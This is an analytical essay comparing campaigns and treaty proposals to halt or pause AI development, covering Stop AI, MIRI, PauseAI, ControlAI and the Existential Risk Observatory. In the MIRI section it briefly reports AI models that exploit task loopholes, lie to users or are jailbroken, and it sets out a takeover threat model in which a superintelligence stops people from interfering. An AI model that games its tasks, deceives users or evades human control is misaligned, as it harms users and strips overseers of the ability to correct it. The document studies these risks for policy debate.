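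That story applies to machines that maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. It has little bearing on a model in a data centre that depends on people for its power and chips, unless such models are a step towards the self-sustaining kind. Its crucial claim, that no control system could keep the evolution in check, rests on Yampolskiy's list of limits to control and comes with an invitation to help formalise the argument. One commenter objected that only a fringe minority believes the 99 per cent figure, even among people who worry about AI risk. That doesn't refute the argument, but readers have little reason to adopt such an extreme number before someone has worked out the model behind it.

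Christiano offers a different reason for doubt. He has argued that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within a certain time or provably impossible. That time is ten years in the passage Yampolskiy quotes, but a hundred in the summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019). On either version, a few years without a solution is weak evidence that none exists. Bergal (2019) summarised Christiano's view as being that people should infer little about how hard many safety problems are from the failure to solve them so far.

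Seven years after that interview, researchers have neither a general solution nor an accepted proof of impossibility. This is somewhat worrying if the right timescale is ten years and unremarkable if it is a hundred. Alignment may also not be a clean problem. Christiano allowed for this, and thought a messy problem would need more concerted effort but would tend to break down into many relatively easy tasks. His point is strongest against people who infer impossibility from the lack of progress. It is weaker against Stop AI, whose argument rests on what experiments can show and would be the same if researchers were making rapid progress. It also doesn't reassure anyone who thinks a solution exists but will come too late.

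Christiano's idea of success is a better reply to the word "forever". As Bergal reports it, he thinks alignment requires people to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them, not to ensure that every future intelligence is aligned. Under that standard, a developer doesn't need a permanent guarantee. But people would have to trust machines with later decisions, and someone who wants humans to remain in charge may refuse.

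Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether control is impossible. Druzin and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, and the experiments that Uuk and colleagues graded could not establish what every possible design will do.

### Impossible to align, but worth building

Believing that alignment is impossible doesn't even commit a person to slowing AI down. One critic of the March 2023 pause letter doubts that anyone can align AGI, arguing that people disagree too much about values for a machine to share them all, and that nothing people do today could stop its values from drifting later. This critic is happy for safety research to continue but opposes any attempt to halt or restrict AI development.

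The critic disagrees with Stop AI about what happens if alignment fails. Stop AI expects extinction. The critic thinks this might happen, but also that technology has done more than anything else to reduce suffering, and that AGI would reduce it greatly in any future where people survived. They also disagree about enforcement. The critic expects a ban to drive research into private basements and secret government programmes, and considers governments the most dangerous owners of the technology. For the critic, the belief that alignment is impossible even counts against a pause. A plausible path to alignment would make the critic more open to delay, because the time could then be put to use.

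Stop AI barely explains how a permanent ban would be enforced. It hopes to draw 3.5 per cent of Americans into peaceful protest, a figure it takes from research on resistance to tyrannical governments. It then hopes to help people in China and Russia resist their governments if those governments will not listen, and writes, "We have faith that they will want what we want."

### Blockades, a trial and a missing founder

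The protests have stayed far below that scale. In October 2024 Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate. Its members planned to repeat it until a court kept them in custody, and then to plead necessity, the defence that a person may break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. On 22 February 2025 protesters chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that autumn and gave up after 30 days.

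Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. A jury convicted her in June 2026 of trespassing, unlawful assembly, refusing to disperse and interfering with a business, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the business charge on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail but required her to serve only seven, which she began on 14 August.

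Stuart Russell, who had helped with the 2023 pause letter, testified for her. He argued that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to provide rigorous safety guarantees, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). He had earlier written, in a line Yampolskiy quotes, that solving the safety problem well enough to move forward "seems to be feasible but not easy", so at that time he would not have met Stop AI's test for federal regulators.

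The group has also faced questions about violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute and then disappeared. Goldman reports that he suggested giving up nonviolence during the dispute. When Kaufmyn's trial began, nobody in the group had seen him since. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. Stop AI said the suspect had never been a member. It said he had once asked on its public forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. It added that its present leaders were committed to nonviolence and that it had removed both founders in 2025. Yet Gazetteer SF reported that Reichstadter spoke at the group's press conference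 in June 2026, and described him as still affiliated.

By January 2026 the group was calling on its social media page for a permanent global ban on superintelligence, a narrower target than the GPT-4-class models in the proposal. This may be only a change of wording, since members at the June press conference still wanted to stop AGI too. Kaufmyn said they were shifting their attention from the companies to San Francisco's city legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". About 20 protesters came to City Hall to hear her announce her sentence.

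## MIRI's call for a worldwide halt until alignment is solved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a halt almost as sweeping as Stop AI's, but it does not argue that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares's book of September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would lead to extinction if people built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Better techniques and a better understanding could therefore change the outcome. People often assume that MIRI considers alignment impossible, and the book's title encourages this reading because it omits these conditions.

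Yudkowsky had already written in TIME in March 2023 that caring about people "could in principle be imbued into an AI but we are not ready". He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, half the time the field had taken to reach its current abilities. By giving an estimate, he implied that the problem could be solved. He used "safe" to mean only "not killing literally everyone", whereas Stop AI demands proof of permanent safety.

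MIRI also faults the institutions in charge. Yudkowsky complained that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out alignment, that DeepMind had no plan at all, and that the whole field would have to close if held to bridge-building standards. He also said that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. This resembles the competence diagnosis, but MIRI doesn't conclude that better supervisors would solve the problem. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". A licensing office would help little if its staff couldn't tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

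### Why MIRI expects alignment to fail

MIRI's argument starts with how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and this process also produces whatever goals the system has. Scher and colleagues grant that researchers can sometimes find and activate the parts of a network associated with particular inputs or outputs. But nobody can edit the weights to give a system a chosen goal.

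Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't establish what a system will do elsewhere. The agent that ran to the coin's old position had behaved correctly until researchers moved the coin. A system far more capable than people would have options that no training example covered, including ways to stop people interfering with it. Yudkowsky thinks the most likely result is an AI that neither loves nor hates people but has another use for their atoms. Scher and colleagues add that it might also kill people deliberately, to keep them from building a rival.

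As evidence, MIRI cites current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. It also cites jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developers tried to prevent. MIRI considers these problems far easier than aligning a superintelligence, so it sees the failure to solve them as a bad sign. The lying is better evidence than the jailbreaks. A jailbroken model obeys the wrong person, which shows that training is unreliable but not that the model has aims of its own.

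Yudkowsky argues that because extinction is irreversible, alignment has to work on "the first really critical try". Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, which would limit the value of practice on weaker systems. Much of the dispute about MIRI's position is over whether they are right about this, and experiments on current models can't settle the question.

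There may also be little warning. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can do AI research, it might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for reaching that point range from 2028 to 2033. Nobody can calculate in advance which training run would go too far, so MIRI concludes that everyone should stop well short of it until researchers have solved alignment.

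### The draft treaty's limits on training

In TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would come down as algorithms improved. Scher and three colleagues developed these ideas into a draft treaty in November 2025. In a 2026 conference version, they present the treaty as a way to carry out the prohibition called for in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

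The United States and China would lead the coalition. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Under this definition even a benevolent system would count if it had the ability. Since nobody could safely test for that, the rules that matter in practice are limits on training compute:

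| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medicine.

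Developers had already passed MIRI's upper limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP, when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. MIRI set it low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation. People could go on using existing models, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from changing them much. Stop AI would destroy models as capable as GPT-4 and set a cap a trillion times lower than MIRI's.

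### Chips and research

Inspectors can enforce a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre, but could keep using them remotely. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small experiments could continue, but a prohibited run on undeclared hardware would be very slow.

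At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the computations operators had reported. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. The authors think secure monitoring devices on the chips themselves might eventually replace many inspections, but would take two to five years to develop. New chips would be easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

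A limit on computation would not stay effective for long by itself. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could train it in a week on 16 undeclared chips. A single invention can also produce about two years of progress at once, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did when it cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

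The draft therefore restricts research too, which it calls "normally a bad idea" but unavoidable here. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft considers this manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work.

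### Who decides when the halt ends

Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, although Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means" and gives no end date. They hope that superintelligence, "when eventually developed", will benefit humanity. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success going back years and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence. They leave the exact conditions open and say that world leaders might want to add others, such as a remedy for mass unemployment.

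The decision to end the halt would be political. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The technical body could propose a higher compute limit, but either government could veto it. The body's director could change the limit alone only in an emergency, and for no more than 30 days. So a scientific consensus that alignment was solved would not end the halt if Washington or Beijing disagreed. Unlike Stop AI, MIRI doesn't require officials to believe that no solution exists.

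### Preparing for decades

Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they want governments to be ready in case it is very hard. If it turned out to be easier, leaders could end the halt early. Even then, Scher and colleagues expect that leaders would want years to deal with dangers that solving alignment would not remove, including mass unemployment, human misuse of AI and the concentration of power in a few hands.

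Their figures on algorithms suggest another reason to prepare for a long halt from the start. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, ten years of unrestricted research would cut the computation needed for dangerous training by a factor of about 59,000. Some of this progress would be tolerable during a short pause. But governments that had planned only for a short pause, and had not restricted research, might by the end of it be unable to detect the training they wanted to prevent.

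Some AI companies hope to solve alignment sooner by having AI do the research. MIRI allows that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but calls it "an irresponsible gamble". The first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust help from a system that might itself be misaligned.

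### Could anyone enforce it?

The most controversial part of Yudkowsky's article was about enforcement. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed the treaty, and to accept some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for violence or for nuclear strikes. In notes he added to the TIME text over the next two days, he replied that every law is ultimately backed by force and that he was only being honest about what enforcement could involve. He opposed the first use of nuclear weapons, and the risk he meant was that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike.

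He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. That reply is strong, because a strike on a data centre in Russia, which has nuclear weapons, would be very different. A third commenter called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 20 per cent.

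The draft treaty reduces this problem by making China a founding member, but it still allows force. Outside emergencies, states would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy the chips by military action, whether or not the offending country had joined. The draft forbids using such action as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a regime.

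Inspectors might also fail to find a violation in time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. At the speed per chip they assume for a group of 16, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the prohibited level in about 12 days. Such a run would be smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-V3, but its owners could keep going. To find clusters of this size, the plan would depend heavily on sales records, informers and inspections of suspected sites. Those inspections require a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, as the draft expects both to do anyway.

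Neither Yudkowsky nor Scher's team thought governments were ready to agree to any of this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries. They judged in November 2025 that the full version would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but that waiting would make it harder. If developers first produce a model that can do much of their research, governments will have to supervise how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

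### Surveillance and lost benefits

Even the present version would give governments considerable powers to track chips, examine training data and monitor scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but reply that the current course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but it has less force on MIRI's own assumptions, under which nobody would control the superintelligence. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. They argue that without limits on research, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

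They also admit that a halt would sacrifice benefits. Existing models and specialised tools would remain, but some people think these are not enough. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter suggested that doctors might never greatly extend human life without superintelligence. Anyone who believed this and cared mainly about people alive now, the commenter wrote, would see a 30-year ban as mass manslaughter, causing between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths from ageing. Another participant pointed out that even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

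If superintelligence would prevent all 1.9 billion deaths and a halt would remove the extinction risk entirely, a halt would save more of the people alive today only if that risk were above about 24 per cent. This calculation favours the critic because it assumes that superintelligence would arrive immediately and end ageing on its first day. Any delay in either would lower the threshold.

### How certain does MIRI need to be?

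Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the obvious result of building superintelligence under present conditions, and many readers who worry about AI find him overconfident. In its proposed treaty, MIRI tries to make its case without relying on his certainty. It argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

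A 10 per cent risk is a strong reason not to carry on as before, but it doesn't by itself show that governments should choose a halt of several decades over a five-year pause or strict licensing. To justify the longer halt, Scher and colleagues need their other claim, that nobody, however competent, could safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They acknowledge that they don't fully defend this claim in the paper, and the experiments that Uuk and colleagues graded don't establish it either.

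One LessWrong commenter objected that a halt makes sense only if alignment is hard but solvable, because it would needlessly delay the benefits of AI if alignment is easy and merely postpone catastrophe if alignment is impossible. The commenter thought the hard-but-solvable case unlikely and doubted that researchers would learn much during a halt, because engineers improve things by building them and seeing how they fail. Another participant answered that nobody knows which case is true, and that governments need time to prepare whichever it is.

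The doubt about learning is harder to answer. Under the draft, researchers could study existing models and might get permission for larger training runs to evaluate safety. But if MIRI is right that the worst problems appear only in systems too dangerous to build, success with weaker systems would be limited evidence that a method was ready for superintelligence. Researchers would need a theory that could predict how a much more capable system would behave before anyone built it. Otherwise the monitored project would have to proceed in small steps, with some risk at each.

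## Three conditional pauses: PauseAI, ControlAI and the Existential Risk Observatory

MIRI would let world leaders decide exactly when a halt should end. Three other campaign groups wrote conditions into their demands. PauseAI wants the training of the most powerful models to stop now and resume only when people know how to make them safe. ControlAI published a plan in 2024 to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while governments build new institutions. The Existential Risk Observatory would let development continue until public testing bodies judge it too dangerous.

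### PauseAI's open-ended pause

PauseAI began in 2023 and is active in more than 15 countries. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a worldwide pause on training systems beyond GPT-4's level until people can build them safely and "keep them under democratic control". The pause would cover any general model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seems likely to outperform GPT-4. The compute limit is ten times MIRI's. A new international agency would approve training runs and releases, and allow runs above the limits only with a guarantee of safety.

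PauseAI writes that alignment "may be unsolvable" and that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". Its proposal already implied this, because a pause that ends only when people know how to build safe systems would last forever if nobody could build them. By saying so explicitly, PauseAI tells people who expect a permanent halt that it would accept one.

Someone who thinks alignment is solvable but far off can therefore support the proposal as time for research, while someone who thinks alignment is impossible can support the same proposal as a permanent ban. They would disagree only if somebody claimed to have solved alignment. PauseAI's agency could examine that claim, whereas Stop AI, whose founders came from PauseAI, would hire only officials who had already rejected it.

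Under PauseAI's proposal, solving alignment would not be enough to end the pause. PauseAI also requires "strong democratic control", because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control. That condition would matter most if alignment succeeded and the superintelligence obeyed its owners.

By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was calling the pause "temporary", though it kept the clause about an unsolvable problem. It now defined the limit as a score of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, instead of by comparison with GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 had scored about that, so the change made the limit easier to measure without moving it much. In 2024 PauseAI had wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty, but it now wanted a faster process that no single country could veto.

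In a version dated April 2026, PauseAI (2026) would give countries a veto at a later stage. A large enough coalition could block deployment of a superhuman system even if the system was safe, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. The veto makes democratic control more concrete, but it also means a solution that every scientist accepts might go unused.

### Would careful companies lose their lead?

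OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who worried about the dangers of AI. A pause might let less cautious companies catch up before the race resumed. PauseAI accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that this would be "a fair concern" if the pause had a fixed length. But it wants the pause to last until people can prove that AI can be built safely, so none of the newcomers should end up building unsafe AI.

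A proof that safe AI is possible wouldn't make every company use the safe method, so the international agency would have to keep checking training runs after the pause ended, which PauseAI's treaty provides for. The larger difficulty is that PauseAI expects politicians to compromise on its proposal. If they agreed to a two-year halt, for example, the careful companies could lose their lead and gain nothing in return.

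PauseAI also describes the condition for lifting its pause in more than one way. Sometimes it asks for "a good enough consensus" that people can align AI of any power, and sometimes for provably safe AI. Scientists could reach a consensus long before anyone had a proof, and the answer about careful companies relies on the stricter condition, provable safety.

Others object that researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by building it. PauseAI would approve some larger training runs for this purpose if researchers could assure their safety. This condition is partly circular, because researchers would be using the runs to learn how to assure the safety of larger models. If progress stalls, PauseAI's fallback is to enhance human intelligence with other technologies.

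A long pause could also end with a jump in the computing power used to develop AI. If the computing power a given sum buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. PauseAI would therefore restrict better chips and algorithms too, though it admits that algorithms are harder to police.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes argue that the common belief that governments will never agree to a pause is self-fulfilling, since people who think nobody can stop the race don't try. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them in 2026 but wanted to see more public support before acting. PauseAI cites polls in which most Americans favour a pause, but agreeing with a pollster puts little pressure on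 politicians, and the movement's largest protest had drawn 300 people. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would back a better one. They chose it partly because a movement needs a single clear demand. Joining a PauseAI march is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks a pause is the best policy.

### Twenty years to build institutions

Andrea Miotti, the director of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us," they wrote, and they proposed three phases:

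- Phase 0, Safety: countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. Carried out correctly, these measures should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability: international institutions keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue developer.
- Phase 2, Flourishing: researchers develop a science of intelligence, ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design.

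The 20 years is the minimum time the controls should hold, not a forecast of when researchers will succeed. Nothing in the three phases suggests that a developer could start building superintelligence in year 21 if researchers had failed. The last phase assumes that they can succeed, at least for "transformative AI under human control", so the plan rests on the present-methods diagnosis. But two of its three phases are about institutions. The plan evidently assumes that governments as they stood could not sustain a halt long enough for the science to catch up.

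The blogger starship006 (2024) thought the conditions for safety, which include a ban on AI that improves other AI and a limit on general intelligence, would be costly and probably unpopular. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, an entry in a 2025 exercise in finding flaws in the plan, made the more damaging criticism that states lack incentives to join the treaty system. Without the main AI powers, the controls would not last even two years, let alone 20.

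ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that individual countries legislate first and then build pressure for a treaty. They would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research, and license advanced AI development. Before running a model, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

When asked about China in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti replied that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, and that America should start with bilateral agreements. This argument gives a government a new reason to join only if it shares his view of the danger, so ControlAI puts most of its effort into persuading politicians that the danger is real.

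### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI started approaching British politicians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. By 5 May 2026, about three staff members had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures for a campaign statement, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest. They also counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

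The number of signatures overstates support for a halt, because a politician who wanted only a licensing office could sign the British statement. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". In Canada, ControlAI went further, with a statement calling for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

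Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the British campaign, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Such investment is compatible with a ban limited to superintelligence, but her complaint that Britain depends on American and Chinese models would make sense even if AI posed no danger of extinction.

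The campaign led to two debates in the Lords. In the January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer cited Baroness Warnock's committee on embryo research. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, so it settled the moral question before the technology arrived. This is a good precedent for setting a limit in advance, though counting days is much easier than measuring how close a model is to superintelligence.

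In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and commit the government to seeking an international ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has also rejected a "kill switch". The bill's second reading is due on 13 November, but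 bills without government support rarely pass.

ControlAI now talks more about prohibition than about a 20-year pause. Miotti argues that "simply slowing down" would do nothing about the threat, and the stated purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence. The group has not necessarily adopted the impossibility diagnosis, however. Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control", so his ban would not apply to a system that people could control.

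The bill uses a different definition, which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes as covering any system that could seriously damage national security "because of its capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. A perfectly obedient system might have that capability, in which case the bill would ban it too. Whether solving the control problem would make any difference to the ban therefore depends on the definition.

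### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, thought a pause in 2024 would be premature and politically unattractive, because AI could still do a lot of good and the advances still needed for AGI might take a long time. In an article for TIME that November, the group proposed a treaty under which countries would halt potentially unsafe training only "once we get too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when that point had been reached. The group judged all existing AI to be far below the danger level, so the treaty would not have stopped anything when it came into force.

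Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) worked out the details the following March in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold. Models above it would be tested at intervals during training, and testers could examine their inner workings. Auditors would check each developer's security and risk management procedures. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause its development. ControlAI's Miotti had once proposed that a single multinational laboratory build the models forbidden to everyone else, but Scholefield and colleagues would exempt no international institute.

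The proposal doesn't depend on whether alignment is possible. In TIME, the Existential Risk Observatory called alignment a "problematic solution from the start", because progress was slow, people disagree about values, and one friendly AI would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one. In a discussion of its *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the group added that a treaty that kept anyone from building unsafe systems would make alignment unnecessary. If alignment proved impossible, the halt would start at the danger line and never end.

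### Who has to prove what

PauseAI would forbid training above its limits until there is a guarantee of safety, so a developer who wants to proceed needs evidence that training is safe. The Observatory's treaty would allow training until an institute judges that it has become too dangerous, so the evidence has to come from whoever wants to stop it. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because training would then stay stopped under PauseAI's rule but continue under the Observatory's treaty.

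The reversal is only partial, because the Observatory's proposal puts the burden of proof back on the developer once a model approaches the danger line. The Observatory said in TIME that developers could go on building more general AI if they demonstrated that its risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, which it gave as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. But nuclear accidents kill far fewer people than extinction would. For eight billion people, an annual extinction risk of 0.002 per cent amounts to 160,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk that precisely.

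Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes should be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but that development should pause if they "determine" that it does. An institute could easily reach neither conclusion, and the paper doesn't explain what should happen then. It does describe the wider dispute over who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries must, though they concede that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a bioweapon. A similar trial for loss of control is hard to design, because a trial that demonstrated the danger might cause an actual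 disaster.

MIRI's Aaron Scher gave the best reason for stopping earlier. "We also don't know where the line is," he said in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and took this as grounds to stop now or soon. The Observatory answers that the question will remain difficult but somebody has to answer it, and that the institutes have the expertise and are independent of the companies. That makes them the best available judges, but not necessarily good enough ones. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that small changes in a test's wording can alter its result, and that Britain's own institute says testing cannot certify a system as safe. The Observatory also warned that another breakthrough might bring AGI within a few months' training. That possibility is a good reason to have a treaty ready, but it also makes it more likely that a model would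 cross the line between two tests.

The institutes would also need to trust one another. Some may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so the United States might have to accept a Chinese assessment of a Chinese model. The Observatory's article listed China among the countries with an institute, but Scholefield and colleagues noted four months later that China had no official one, only five organisations that together did similar work.

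Waiting may not make agreement much easier either. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that geopolitics is dismantling even a pause triggered by agreed thresholds. Chatham House suggests that durable rules may come only after a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond only to concrete harm. In the meantime, they want to require companies to report incidents, hoping the reports will build support for a treaty.

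## The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In a single sentence of 30 words, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and gives two conditions for lifting it. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, by contrast, each published pages of detail about how a halt would work.

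According to its short preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A senator with private doubts about superintelligence may stay quiet until she learns how many others share them. A statement can create common knowledge without including a plan, and a detailed plan would probably have reduced the number of signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI signed although he would have written a different text, according to the blogger Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Zvi felt the same way.

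### What the sentence leaves open

The signatories call for a "prohibition" without mentioning any law, treaty or penalty. But Max Tegmark, president of the institute that organised the statement, said in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* that he wanted to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in".

The prohibition would apply to development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept the system in the laboratory. It is unclear where development begins. Zvi thinks the ban should cover only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI products unaffected. Others might include any research that leads toward superintelligence.

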